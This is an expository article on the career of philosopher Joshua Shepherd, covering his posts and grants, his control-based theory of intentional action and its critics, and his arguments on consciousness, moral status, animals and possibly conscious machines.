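# Joshua Shepherd: career and work of a philosopher of agency and consciousness

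## Who is Joshua Shepherd, and what posts has he held?

Joshua Shepherd is a philosopher of mind and action. Since May 2023 he has been an ICREA Research Professor at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). ICREA, a foundation backed by the Catalan government, employs him permanently to do research there. Most of his work is about what it is to act and why consciousness matters morally. He has written a book on each topic, *The Shape of Agency* (2021) and *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), and in both he draws on psychology and neuroscience as well as philosophy.

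Philosophers use some of the words in these questions more narrowly than most people do. A mental state has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Smelling coffee meets this definition, but knowing your postcode while you are sound asleep does not. Pleasure and pain count, and so does a purely visual or auditory experience, as the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group points out in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*.

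An entity has *moral status* if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but kicking a parked bicycle may wrong only its owner, because the bicycle has no interests.

*Agency* is the capacity to act. A patient whose leg jumps when a doctor taps her knee is not acting, because the movement merely happens to her, but she does act when she gets up and walks out. In *The Contours of Control* (2014), Shepherd ties agency to control. On his view, a being that cannot exercise any control is not an agent, and so cannot act intentionally, responsibly or rationally, or have free will. Much of his research is about what conscious experience contributes to that control.

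### Training in the United States

Shepherd majored in communications and worked as a newspaper journalist for a year after college, he told OASIS, a conference series on language and ontology that had invited him to speak in 2023. He read philosophy on his own in those years, and for a time did not know it could be a career.

Most of the dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Shepherd publishes through ICREA. He took an M.A. in philosophy at Colorado State University (2007–2009) and a Ph.D. at Florida State University (2009–2013). His doctoral supervisor was Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action best known for his work on intention, self-control and free will. His dissertation, "Intentional Control and Consciousness", addressed both main subjects of his later work, agency and consciousness.

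He published early. Six journal articles carry the dates 2012 and 2013, among them a set of experimental studies on free will and consciousness, a paper on whether conscious deciding is an illusion, and "Situationism and agency", which he wrote with Mele. None of the six has moral status as its subject. They are about action, about how people understand one another's minds, and about theories of consciousness. The dissertation's theme ran on in papers that came out after he had left Florida, such as "Conscious control over action" (2015) and "Conscious action/Zombie action" (2016). (A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person and has no experience at all.)

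### Oxford, 2013–2017

The ethical question seems to have become prominent in Shepherd's work at Oxford. His first job there, in 2013–2014, was as a postdoctoral research fellow at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. The university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics had opened the neuroethics centre in January 2009 with money from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Past Projects* page lists five areas in which the neuroethics centre worked. One was free will, responsibility and addiction, which was close to what he had already been doing. Another was "borderline consciousness and severe neurological impairment", which raises the different question of what doctors and families owe to a patient who may or may not be having any experiences.

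In 2014 he won his own funding to work on that kind of problem, a Society and Ethics Fellowship from the Wellcome Trust worth £140,424. His project, "The ethical significance of consciousness for bioethics", ran until 2017. The scheme was for postdoctoral scholars without a permanent post who wanted an extended period to work on one project. It covered a salary and research expenses, according to a copy of the call on Mladiinfo, a site that circulates funding notices.

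Shepherd had three goals for the fellowship. He first meant to develop an account of the value of consciousness that reflected the differences between its forms and levels and fit the science. He then meant to work out the place of consciousness in the ethical concepts of moral status, well-being and morally responsible agency, and finally to apply the results to new issues in biomedical research. *Consciousness and Moral Status* is the fellowship's main product.

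He was also a Junior Research Fellow of Jesus College from 2014 to 2017. Oxford colleges give these fellowships to early-career researchers for a few years, providing college membership and time to write. During the fellowship, he taught philosophy of mind and philosophy of cognitive science, advised the college's graduate philosophers, and led or helped run a graduate seminar in practical ethics four times.

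Fourteen of his journal articles date from 2014 to 2017, though he must have begun some of them in Florida. In one, *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness*, Shepherd (2017) rejects the view, which many people find obvious, that a being is especially wrong to kill if it is self-conscious, or able to think of itself as itself. The best-known defences of this view assume that self-consciousness makes other important things possible, and he thinks those assumptions about its function are unwarranted. A more direct defence holds that self-consciousness is valuable in itself, but he replies that any such value is too small to yield strong reasons against killing.

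He also wrote for general readers. In April 2016, *The Conversation* published his article on whether octopuses are conscious. By his own count, it had 81,713 reads in its first week.

### Ottawa and Barcelona, 2017–2023

Shepherd moved to Carleton University in Ottawa in 2017 as a tenure-track assistant professor, a probationary post that becomes permanent if the university is satisfied with the holder's work. He became an associate professor in 2020. When Carleton announced his arrival, it gave the title of his forthcoming book as *Consciousness, Value, and Moral Status*, but Routledge published it as *Consciousness and Moral Status*.

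A post like his at Carleton is more secure than a fellowship but leaves less time free. He lists ten courses taught there between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, from a first-year introduction to advanced classes on agency and the philosophy of psychology. He also lists service on committees for hiring, colloquia, and tenure and promotion.

A second post, which overlapped with the first, gave him time for research. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, awarded him a five-year Starting Grant for a project called "Rethinking Conscious Agency", which he held at the University of Barcelona. The *Joshua Shepherd* page of LOGOS, the analytic philosophy group he belonged to there, dates the project from 1 May 2018 to 30 April 2023. In his CV he calls himself the project's principal investigator, the person who leads a grant and is responsible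 for it, while the European Moral Psychology Research Group's *Dr Joshua Shepherd* page lists him as both "Research Professor" at Barcelona and assistant professor at Carleton. Either way, the post depended on the grant, which let him hire researchers and run workshops on a scale that a philosophy department's own budget rarely allows.

During the same years he held an award from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that runs long-term research programmes across countries and fields. Farrow (2019), in *Meet the 2019-2021 cohort of CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars*, reported that CIFAR chose 14 early-career researchers from 217 eligible applicants in 37 countries. Shepherd was one of three who joined the programme on brain, mind and consciousness, along with Megan Peters of the University of California, Irvine, and Filip Van Opstal of the University of Amsterdam. Each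 scholar received 100,000 Canadian dollars in unrestricted research money, a senior mentor and training in leadership and communication. According to Carleton University's *Carleton Philosophy Professor Named CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar* (2019), he was the second Carleton researcher to win the award, and he was then studying how parts of the brain and parts of conscious experience support skilled action such as playing the piano, shooting a basketball or dancing ballet.

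The CIFAR money was unrestricted, so he could spend it on whatever his research needed, whereas the Wellcome and ERC grants each funded a project he had described in advance. The award also brought him into meetings that philosophers seldom attend. He told OASIS about one at which CIFAR asked engineers, physicists, neuroscientists and microbiologists to spend two days finding a problem facing humanity and a research question that might help with it. He found it "kind of scary" and at times a little silly, but several research projects came out of it.

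Sources give different dates for this award. CIFAR's profile, *Joshua Shepherd*, gives 2019–2021, and a copy of its programme notice gives that cohort's active term as 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2021. Shepherd's CV and his current ICREA profile, *Shepherd, Joshua*, give 2019–2022. Most likely, the formal appointment lasted two years and his involvement lasted longer, since he spoke at the programme's Amsterdam meeting in July 2022 and co-led two small CIFAR grants that ran from 2020 to 2022. CIFAR may instead have extended the term because of the pandemic, but that is a guess. Because CIFAR made the award, its dates are safer for the formal term.

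### How an ICREA professorship works

Shepherd's European project ended on 30 April 2023, and his ICREA post began in May. He had not planned this. He told OASIS that the grant brought him to Barcelona and that he found the new job while he was there.

ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, is a non-profit foundation dating from 2001. The Catalan minister for research and universities chairs its board. ICREA has no campus. According to its *Who we are* page, it employs more than 300 researchers and places them in 48 host universities and research centres across Catalonia. A professor therefore has two affiliations, one with ICREA as the employer and one with the host as the place of work. Shepherd's host is UAB's philosophy department. The contract is permanent and equivalent to tenure. The salary matches that of a full professor at a Catalan public university,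 and the professor has no obligation to teach or do administration.

ICREA's selection process is long. The rules described here date from 2025 and 2026, a few years after Shepherd applied, and some details may have changed. Each applicant must name four referees and find at least one Catalan institution willing to host them (ICREA 2025). ICREA does not recruit in every field every year. Its 2025 call offered 20 posts in the experimental and engineering sciences and left the humanities, social sciences and life sciences to 2026.

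According to ICREA's (2026) guidance for evaluators, five panels, including one for the humanities, then assess the applications. Members first sort the applicants into competitive and uncompetitive. They then work alone, without knowing who else is on the panel, and write a report on each remaining candidate near their own field, with a grade from 1 to 10. The grades are used only to produce a shortlist, typically about a third of the candidates, and any member can add a name to it without giving a reason. After a second round of individual assessment, the panel meets and ranks the candidates by consensus, without a vote. ICREA tells evaluators to judge only excellence and leadership, to distrust journal metrics, and to apply no quotas by discipline, sex or nationality. Its managers take no part in the decision.

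Although the post is permanent, an outside committee reviews each professor after three years and every five years after that, and a good review raises their salary. On that schedule, Shepherd's first review was due in 2026.

The sources also disagree about when Shepherd left Carleton University. An older Carleton staff page, *Joshua Shepherd*, describes him as an associate professor "on leave from 2023-2025", but his CV lists the post as ending in 2023. The page appears to date from about the time he left, since it gives his courses for 2022–23 and lists as forthcoming several papers that came out in 2023. If so, it describes planned leave and doesn't show that he kept the post until 2025. ICREA's 2025 rules also forbid its professors to hold a permanent position outside Catalonia, even part-time. If the same rule applied in 2023, he could hardly have held the Carleton and ICREA professorships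 together. It is reasonable to conclude that his work at Carleton ended in 2023, though the date he formally gave up the post is less certain.

His record at UAB fits the terms of the job. He lists one course there, a master's class on philosophical method that he co-taught in autumn 2025, and he has supervised four master's theses. The rest of his time is free for research. Since 2024 that research has centred on creative thinking, supported by a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

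## What is his account of agency, and what did the European grant support?

Shepherd wrote his dissertation about control, and eight years later he built a general theory of agency on the same idea in *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021). The book starts from an old puzzle about how doing something differs from having it happen to you. Causing things is not enough to make something an agent, because hogweed causes rashes but doesn't act in the sense that interests philosophers. We also can't identify an action by how the movement looks. A woman's arm may rise in the same way whether she raises it or someone else lifts it.

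Shepherd offers more precise versions of concepts such as "control", "intentional" and "skill", rather than trying to capture exactly what people mean by them. He hopes these versions will help us understand agents even where they conflict with ordinary usage. Several of the disputes about the book are really about how much of this conflict readers should accept.

### Succeeding by a fluke

Many philosophers think that a movement is an intentional action only if a mental state, such as an intention, causes it. Shepherd accepts a version of this view, which is called causalism. It has a well-known difficulty. Mele, Shepherd's former supervisor, describes a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the result he intended, but he did not knock the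 glass over intentionally.

Philosophers call this *deviant causation*. A causalist will want to add that the intention must cause the movement "in the right way", but must then explain what the right way is without assuming the idea of intentional action. Timothy Williamson, among others, thinks the theory has already failed because of this problem.

Shepherd's own example of deviant causation comes from his last high school basketball game. His team led the defending state champions by one point, with little time left, when it lost the ball. An opponent ran for the basket, jumped with his back to the hoop, and flipped the ball up. It reached the rim with a strange spin that pulled it over and in. Shepherd likes to think that deviance occurred twice. The intention was so audacious that it unnerved the shooter into an ugly shot, and then the spin made up for the terrible angle. The opponent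 may well have intended to score, but on Shepherd's view he did not make the shot intentionally.

### Why one success does not prove control

The opponent scored, but he lacked the ability to do it reliably. If the two teams had replayed that moment a hundred times, with small differences in his jump or the spin of the ball, he would presumably have missed nearly every time.

Shepherd develops this point with an imaginary baseball player, Frankie, who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he might have missed if the ball had come in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired. To find out how much control he has, we need to know how often he would succeed across many such variations.

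Shepherd defines a *plan* as a mental state that represents a goal and a way of reaching it, and that helps move the agent towards that goal. A plan may be an elaborate intention or a simple urge, and it need not take the form of a sentence. On his account, an agent has control over carrying out a plan to the degree that her behaviour would match it across a specified set of circumstances, with the plan helping to cause the behaviour each time. The match may be exact or approximate. If Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye, hitting it 11 times and landing 46 within an inch of it, his control is 0.11 by the exact standard and 0.46 by the looser one.

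The figure depends on which circumstances we include. Shepherd requires a set large enough that adding more cases would barely change the result, and he asks us to state which factors stay fixed and which vary. An amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly everywhere else. Shepherd sees no need to average such results into a single score, because the average would hide the reasons for the differences. He thinks of a person's control as a profile of success rates, one for each kind of situation, though these rates only measure control, which itself consists of whatever causal properties of the agent produce them.

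### From control to intentional action

Shepherd then uses this account to say what the "right way" is. We begin with the actual event and ask how events of that kind tend to go, keeping fixed the facts that matter, such as how anxious and how well rested the agent was. The causation is non-deviant if it meets three conditions:

- The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.
- The behaviour matches the plan about as well as this agent's behaviour normally would in such circumstances.
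- The causal route from plan to behaviour leads to that degree of match often enough.

Shepherd holds that non-deviant causation is just the normal working of the agent, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for a special mechanism behind it.

Someone acts intentionally, then, when they exercise enough control in carrying out a good plan. A plan is good if following it is a reliable way to perform the action. Suppose LeBron plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles, tells his driver the right airport and finds the right plane. He goes to Los Angeles intentionally. If he boards the wrong plane and strong winds blow it to Los Angeles, he does not go there intentionally, because what happens does not follow his plan closely enough. Foreseen side effects are not intentional either. A sniper who knows that his shot will alert the enemy does not alert them intentionally, because alerting them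 is not part of his plan.

A good plan can even rest on a false belief. In one example, a high jumper named Harriet has a vision defect that makes the bar look higher than it is, so she plans to jump harder than she needs to and reliably clears it. With accurate vision she would clear it less often. Shepherd concludes that intentional action depends more on a reliable connection to success than on true beliefs.

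### Do these definitions pick out the right cases?

In January 2021 the American Philosophical Association held a session on the book. *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021) contains the comments of the two critics, Kim Frost and Sarah Paul, and Shepherd's replies.

Paul doubted that the account handles the examples that made deviance a problem. Almost any tremor will knock over a glass or spill a martini, so a trembling hand looks like a reliable route to success, which would make the causation non-deviant on this account. Paul suggested that what matters is whether the content of the plan makes sense of the movement or merely unnerves the agent.

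Shepherd agreed that when success is that easy, the causation is non-deviant. In the book he imagines an angel balanced so precariously on a pin that any movement will make it fall. If the angel plans only to fall, in no particular way, then whatever it does carries out the plan. But he denied that the famous examples are like this. He said that when we picture the spilt martini, we compare it with a more controlled way of spilling that the man may have had in mind, and so the jittery spill seems deviant. The reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on details that the original examples leave out, such as how the man meant to spill his drink. Many readers will feel sure that the spill was a fluke without knowing how he meant to do it.

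Frost made the opposite objection, that some intentional actions involve very little control. The clumsy basketball player knew where the basket was and threw the ball towards it, so Frost thought his basket was hardly an accident. Frost also imagined a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease who shoots blindly and spasmodically into a dark room. If a shot kills the intended victim, Frost argued, this is surely first-degree murder, however unlikely the shot was to succeed. Shepherd replied that parts of what the player did were intentional, though making the basket was not. He did not want moral judgements about the murderer to settle what counts as intentional action, since a person may be fully responsible for something without having done it intentionally in his sense. He added that he was not inclined to argue very hard over the word "intentional".

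Frost also suspected that Shepherd had moved past the problem of deviance without solving it. Shepherd largely accepted this description. He said that there is no solution if a solution has to be some special feature of causation that rules out deviance, and that the right way to solve the problem is to see how to move past it. This claim is more modest than the one in the book, where he promises "a solution that works".

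The most damaging objection concerns statistically reliable luck. In *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, a review for the journal *Mind*, Pavese (2021) describes Alvin, who buys a ticket in his father-in-law's lottery to keep the peace but hopes to lose because he can't stand the prize. He plans to lose by buying a ticket, and he would lose in nearly every variation of the circumstances. On Shepherd's definition he therefore has a great deal of control over losing, but surely nobody controls the outcome of a fair lottery.

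Shepherd had considered a similar case in the book and accepted the awkward result. Mike will win 20 dollars if he rolls anything but a double six, and he rolls a seven. Shepherd compares him with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws and sometimes misses even when he has done everything he can. If reliability is all we can ask of Nash, Shepherd sees no obvious reason to ask more of Mike. (He puts Mike's chance at about 92 per cent too. With two fair dice it is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent, but the argument does not depend on the figure.) He admits that this answer is unintuitive. One could also reply that Nash's success depends on how he throws, whereas Mike's does not. Pavese agrees that control doesn't require perfect reliability, but thinks Shepherd still has to explain why we feel so strongly that lotteries are beyond our control.

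Pavese also sees a possible regress. If planning is an action, it requires control, and control requires a plan, which would require more planning. Shepherd could stop the regress by saying that some plans arise in us without our doing anything. Pavese thinks this move is undesirable in a theory meant to separate actions from mere happenings. But the claim is not obviously false, since people often find themselves with an urge or an intention that they did nothing to form.

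### Agency, skill and knowledge

The second half of the book is about what it is to be an agent, and what it is to be a good one. Shepherd proposes that an agent is a system whose structure makes it appropriate to apply standards to its behaviour, and which can meet at least some of them, though he doesn't offer this as a strict definition. These are often standards of rationality. An animal can look for food in a more or less sensible way, for example, but a falling tree has no standard of its own by which it could fall well or badly. On Paul's reading, the threshold for agency lies somewhere between a single-celled paramecium and a wasp.

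*Skill* is one way of being good at agency. A skilled person succeeds often enough by the standards of some field, such as tennis or carpentry, because she is good at forming plans and has control over her behaviour. The definition does not include knowledge, which Shepherd holds is often critical for skill but not strictly necessary.

Here he disagrees with Pavese, one of the main defenders of *intellectualism*, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth about how one could do it. Pavese argues that nobody can do something intentionally without a true belief about how to do it, and ultimately without knowledge. Shepherd also answers Jason Stanley and Williamson, who understand skill as a disposition to acquire the knowledge that guides action.

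Against this, Shepherd imagines two sprinters, Dan and Dave, who have trained together since childhood under the same coach and have exactly the same beliefs about how to sprint. Dan can reliably run 100 metres in under ten seconds and Dave can't, perhaps because Dan's calf muscles are more elastic. Their beliefs cannot explain this difference in ability. That seems right, but both men have the beliefs, so the example cannot show that a sprinter could manage without any. Shepherd relies on more ordinary cases for that. Mele once went to answer a knock at his office door without, as far as he could recall, any belief about whether he would succeed. Pavese replies that if intending to do something already involves believing that one is likely to do it, Mele did have the belief.

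Pavese also has examples on the other side. Susie thinks that her smoking annoys Joe, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps the packet, which she always does when she smokes. Her plan to annoy him works every time, but Pavese denies that she annoys him intentionally, because the plan rests on a false belief. Harriet's plan also rests on a false belief, yet Shepherd counts her jump as intentional. One possible difference is that Harriet is wrong only about the height of the bar, while Susie is wrong about what produces the effect she wants. If that difference is what matters, a plan needs to be right about more than Shepherd requires, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs knowledge.

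On skill, Pavese appeals to psychology. Experts can adapt to situations they have never met, and in experiments with unfamiliar tools, people seem to do this by drawing on general knowledge of how tools work. Someone who knows what a screwdriver does, for example, can work out that a coin will turn the screw. This is good evidence that human skill depends heavily on knowledge, which Shepherd can accept, but it doesn't show that every possible skilled agent must have knowledge. Pavese's other argument is harder to answer. Success rates may let us predict that an expert will cope with a new tool, but they don't explain why.

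Shepherd gives knowledge a larger role in what he calls *knowledgeable action*, in which the agent knows what she is doing and how. For example, a cook making an omelette may judge, as she works out what to do next, that she is about to fold it. Seeing the pan and feeling herself move may inform this judgement, but Shepherd holds that it is knowledge because she controls her own practical reasoning, which reliably finds a way to succeed or, failing that, the best alternative.

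Paul asked exactly what the cook is supposed to know. If she knows in detail how the omelette is coming along, she would seem to need ordinary evidence, like anyone watching. If she knows only that she is making an omelette, her intention and her senses seem to be enough. Shepherd chose the detailed kind of knowledge and granted that much of it rests on ordinary evidence, but he maintained that control adds something, because the cook can still take the action in directions an observer's evidence would not reveal. He was not sure he had fully answered the worry.

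### Rethinking Conscious Agency

In the book, Shepherd thanks two funders, CIFAR and the European Research Council. The council's grant, number 757698, was worth €1,064,471, according to his CV. The project description on CORDIS, the European Union's public database of the research it funds, lists three aims. The team would develop an account of what acting feels like and of the mechanisms behind the feeling. It would work out what conscious experience contributes to controlling action, for instance in directing mental effort. It would also use psychological methods to find out which aspects of conscious agency shape people's judgements about moral responsibility.

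Four postdoctoral researchers worked on the project with him.

| Researcher | Years | Topics of project publications | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Alsmith | 2019–2020 | The body's role in how we perceive space | Lecturer, King's College London |
| Wayne Christensen | 2019–2022 | How people learn skills and turn thought into action | Postdoc, National University of Singapore |
| Carlota Serrahima | 2021–2023 | Bodily sensation, including period pain | Postdoc, University of Barcelona; later a post at the University of Valencia |
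| Chiara Brozzo | 2021–2023 | Understanding other people's actions; commitment to activity on Facebook | Lecturer, University of Birmingham |

CORDIS's *Rethinking Conscious Agency* page lists 31 publications, of which Shepherd wrote or co-wrote 20, including *The Shape of Agency*. Two of his papers with J. Adam Carter continue the argument about whether control and intentional action require knowledge. Another is about whether an account of skill can be extended to moral skill. A paper with Gunnar Björnsson, on determinism and how people attribute consciousness, is part of the project's experimental work.

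CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes some early results. In "Why does the mind wander?" (2019), Shepherd asks why our attention so often leaves a task when we don't intend it to. He proposes that the brain's cognitive control system, which normally helps keep us on task, unconsciously steers the mind away. The paper outlines ways to test this. In another paper, he argues that the mental states guiding intelligent action combine several formats, so that a plan may draw on images, for example, as well as on thoughts structured like sentences. Alsmith worked with scientists in London on experiments on spatial perception when a person's head and torso face different ways. The report covers May 2021 to October 2022, but most of its text must be older, since it describes the book as due "probably in 2020" and Alsmith as having been on the project for six months.

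According to the same report, the project would produce a model of the components of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the one doing something. Shepherd was working on this before the grant began. In 2017 he published "The experience of acting and the structure of phenomenal consciousness" in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and he gave keynote talks on the subject in Belgium and Oxford. During the grant he wrote about the feeling of mental effort and about flow, the experience of being absorbed in what one is doing. He also wrote a handbook chapter with Myrto Mylopoulos on what agency feels like.

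The promised model may be the one in "Salvaging the 'sense of agency'", which his CV lists as forthcoming in the same journal. Its subtitle, "Metacognitive feelings for flexible behavioral control", connects the sense of agency with control, the central idea of his book. Metacognitive feelings are feelings about one's own mental activity, such as the sense that an answer is on the tip of one's tongue. CORDIS lists neither this paper nor the one from 2017 among the project's results, so the grant can't be credited with all of this work.

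The list includes three papers on moral status, dated 2021, 2022 and 2024. The project's description included plans for work on moral responsibility but not on moral status, so the grant supported research beyond its stated aims.

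## Why does he think consciousness matters morally, and how has his view changed?

Shepherd's theory of agency doesn't settle whose interests matter morally, because a machine that feels nothing might qualify as an agent. In *Consciousness and Moral Status*, he held that a mental life without feeling contains nothing valuable in itself, but he has since become much less sure of this.

The book, which he wrote while on his Wellcome fellowship, begins with a man named Billy lying ill on his couch while a golden retriever whines outside in the rain. Billy knows he should let her in, but it crosses his mind that she is just a dog. Shepherd asks what could justify the idea that her misery counts for less than Billy's.

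His answer depends on the idea of *non-derivative value*, the value a thing has in its own right, apart from its usefulness. Eating good fried okra has this kind of value, he says, while the fryer is valuable only because it gets us the okra. He proposes that an entity has moral status if and only if it has non-derivative value, and that our reasons for treating it in particular ways depend largely on how it has that value. So to find out what we owe a dog, we need to know what is valuable in its mental life.

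### What makes an experience valuable?

Shepherd claims that an experience has non-derivative value, good or bad, if and only if it evaluates something partly through feeling. Pain, pleasure, grief, boredom and fright all qualify.

He defends the claim with two imaginary people. Koharu is an expert wine taster whose emotions have gone flat. She can still tell that a wine is excellent, but she no longer enjoys it, and she says that "there's nothing good about it". Saanvi, who knows little about art, wanders into a dim room of Rothko paintings in London and finds herself weeping in front of a dark red rectangle, without making any explicit judgement. Shepherd thinks only Saanvi's experience is valuable.

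The feeling must also be conscious. Shepherd says that conscious experiences are *present* to the subject, or before her mind, in a way that nothing else is. He borrows an example from Connie Rosati, who imagines a world full of beauty whose only inhabitant never wakes up. If beautiful surroundings were enough to make her life better, we would have some reason to redecorate the rooms of permanently comatose patients, which Rosati finds dubious. Even if the sleeper wakes, she may be indifferent to everything she sees. On Shepherd's account, her life lacks this kind of value while she sleeps because nothing is present to her, and it still lacks it if she wakes up indifferent because she has no feelings about what she experiences.

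The example makes it plausible that beauty doesn't benefit someone who is unaware of it. But the sleeper is also inactive. She has no projects and looks after nobody, so we can learn little from her case about beings that lead active lives without consciousness. Shepherd's later doubts are about such beings.

Shepherd thinks an experience must involve feeling to have value, but that its other parts can add to that value. He therefore rejects the hedonist view that an experience's value depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Grief, for example, involves memories of the person who has died and an understanding of their place in one's life, and Shepherd thinks the raw feeling alone can't explain its value.

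### Evaluative space

To compare minds, Shepherd introduces the idea of an *evaluative space*, the range of evaluative experiences that a subject's mental capacities make possible. He describes this space by its size and internal coherence.

The size of a subject's evaluative space depends on the number, kinds, and subtlety of its capacities for evaluative feeling. A world-class composer can probably get more out of a Debussy étude than a small child, because the composer's capacities for evaluating music are more refined. But the child may get more out of a game of tag, so one subject's space can be larger than another's in some respects and smaller in others.

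Coherence depends on how well memory, reasoning and knowledge connect a subject's experiences. Shepherd illustrates a lack of coherence with research on rabbits, which are poor at transferring what they learn through one eye to the other. A rabbit that has learned to fear a shape seen with its left eye may show no fear when it sees the shape with its right eye. He thinks that, up to some threshold, greater coherence makes more valuable experiences possible, and worse ones too.

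As with control, he resists reducing all this to a single score. He compares the task to ranking a Klee painting and a Miłosz poem by how much beauty each has. His caution is sensible, but it limits the theory's help when we have to choose between two very different animals.

### Machines and the value of intelligence

In the book's sixteenth chapter, Shepherd asks what would follow if some machines were conscious. He imagines one that designs sturdy buildings, a job that might require a very sophisticated ability to evaluate physical materials and their possible uses. None of this would mean much to us, but Shepherd suggests that the machine's experiences as it surveyed a new site might have great value. Another machine might be highly intelligent within its own domain yet reach its goals so simply that it needed almost no evaluative life. Even if it were conscious, he says, it might be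 similar in value to a very simple animal.

The contrast shows why he separates intelligence from moral status, but the building machine's evaluations would have value only if it also felt something in making them. Its skill with materials doesn't guarantee that. Koharu also evaluates with great sophistication, yet Shepherd thinks her experience of wine has no value in itself.

Shepherd uses the same distinction against the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that future beings could have a higher moral status than ours. Agar assumes that humans rank above merely sentient animals because we can engage in practical reasoning, or work out what to do. He thinks practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit, so beings who were much better at it would rank above us. If we can't see why, he says, we should defer to them, as a moderately talented mathematics student defers to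 a better one.

Shepherd replies that practical reasoning can't be sufficient for moral status. If it were, a machine built only to take in his problems and tell him the best thing to do would have moral status similar to his. He thinks Agar "fetishizes smarts", which are useful but not valuable in themselves. He also points out that Agar's appeal to deference can't show that the beings with higher status would be the more intelligent ones.

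Shepherd accepts that beings with higher moral status than ours are possible, but he thinks they would need richer evaluative spaces, not better reasoning. If we had to choose between their survival and ours, he thinks it might make sense to both sides that the higher-status beings should live.

### What the theory implies for animals

Shepherd had already argued that self-consciousness does not make killing especially wrong. In the book he adds that an experience can have value without language or rationality, though either might increase its value. We therefore can't assume that animals' lives contain less value than ours, and he wants to settle the question with evidence from the sciences of animal minds. He would permit uses of animals that cause no suffering, as long as they don't deprive the animals of important sources of good experience or significantly frustrate their goals.

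Jeff McMahan, a philosopher known for his work on the ethics of killing, argues that death harms animals less than it harms people because animals have weaker psychological ties to their own futures. Shepherd replies by imagining a woman whose brain rewires itself so quickly that she loses her skills, interests and many of her memories every 10 to 12 months. He argues that killing her would be as wrong as killing anyone else, even though her ties to her future are weaker than those of many animals.

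He prefers to explain the wrongness of killing by the value of the experiences a being can have. He suggests that we find "incalculable worth" in all but the simplest and dullest conscious lives, and admits that this would require a radical change in how we treat animals. He doesn't claim to have proved that we must draw the line there, but he thinks doing so would be consistent and would avoid the moral risk in our present practices.

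In *The moral status of conscious subjects* (2021), Shepherd defended his starting point more explicitly. He takes a value-first approach, in which we work out what is valuable in a mental life and then see who has it. Many philosophers instead take what he calls a members-first approach. They assume that adult humans have the highest moral status and then look for the feature that gives it to them. Shepherd objects that nobody has justified this assumption.

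The chapter also discusses a policy proposal by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience. Birch had proposed legal protection for a whole order of animals once good experiments find one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. But the philosopher Colin Klein pointed out that research on decapods such as crabs might help to cure cancer, and that Birch's rule doesn't tell us how to weigh this benefit against protecting the animals. Shepherd suggests making precaution proportionate to the richness of an animal's experience, which he now measures by the complexity of single experiences as well as by size and coherence. Spiders, for example, may have sophisticated perception but little motivating feeling, while the reverse may be true of slugs and snails. If so, Shepherd's view would favour protecting slugs and snails first.

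There is no accepted test for richness. Shepherd mentions an index that measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. It can distinguish waking from dreamless sleep in humans but can't yet be used to compare species. He calls his own draft of a legal standard "painfully speculative".

### The 2023 arguments against requiring consciousness

Shepherd had some doubts about the role of consciousness well before he published them. In a 2019 talk, released as a University of Oxford podcast, he denied that the non-conscious parts of a mind have value in their own right, but "without a ton of confidence". In *Non-human moral status* (2023), he argued that the belief that only conscious beings have moral status is too insecure to guide policy. Veit and Browning rejected all three of his arguments in *Defending Sentientism*, a commentary in the same journal.

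One argument starts from *illusionism*, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that our minds create the illusion that it does. If this is true and we still have moral status, something else must give it to us, perhaps our pains or our pursuit of goals, and we have mistaken that thing for the illusory property that seems to come with it. Veit and Browning reply that illusionists accept that suffering exists and deny only that it has the special properties many philosophers attribute to it, so an illusionist can still base moral status on suffering.

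They are right that illusionism gives us no reason to stop caring about feelings in particular. But they concede that the argument applies to anyone who thinks phenomenal properties, narrowly understood, are necessary for moral status, and Shepherd was addressing those people. The argument will still do little to persuade readers who cannot believe illusionism.

Shepherd's argument from human ignorance does not depend on illusionism. When we ask whether a non-conscious mind could contain anything of value, we usually imagine our own mind without consciousness. But we know our mental lives almost entirely through consciousness. If non-conscious states had value, we couldn't discover it by introspection, so our failure to find any is poor evidence that there is none.

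Veit and Browning answer that the problem is a lack of arguments, not a lack of access. They say that simple machines can evaluate things, and that we don't normally think those evaluations matter morally. They want critics to explain why any non-conscious process should matter. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims that such processes do matter, but Shepherd says only that we don't know. Still, our ignorance alone isn't enough reason to take a particular non-conscious system seriously, because then we would have to worry about thermostats too.

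Shepherd's argument from positive goods concerns things that many philosophers believe make a life go well, such as knowledge, achievement and caring relationships. He sees no proof that any of these requires consciousness. He asks us to imagine two non-conscious creatures, one about as simple as a snail and another that raises its young, learns, forms relationships and carries out long-term plans. If consciousness is necessary for moral status, it is permissible to exterminate either of them to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. Shepherd leans towards thinking that the sophisticated creature, at least, deserves protection. He also describes a being like Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who desperately wants to help others before her short life ends. He thinks it would be wrong to interfere arbitrarily with her plans.

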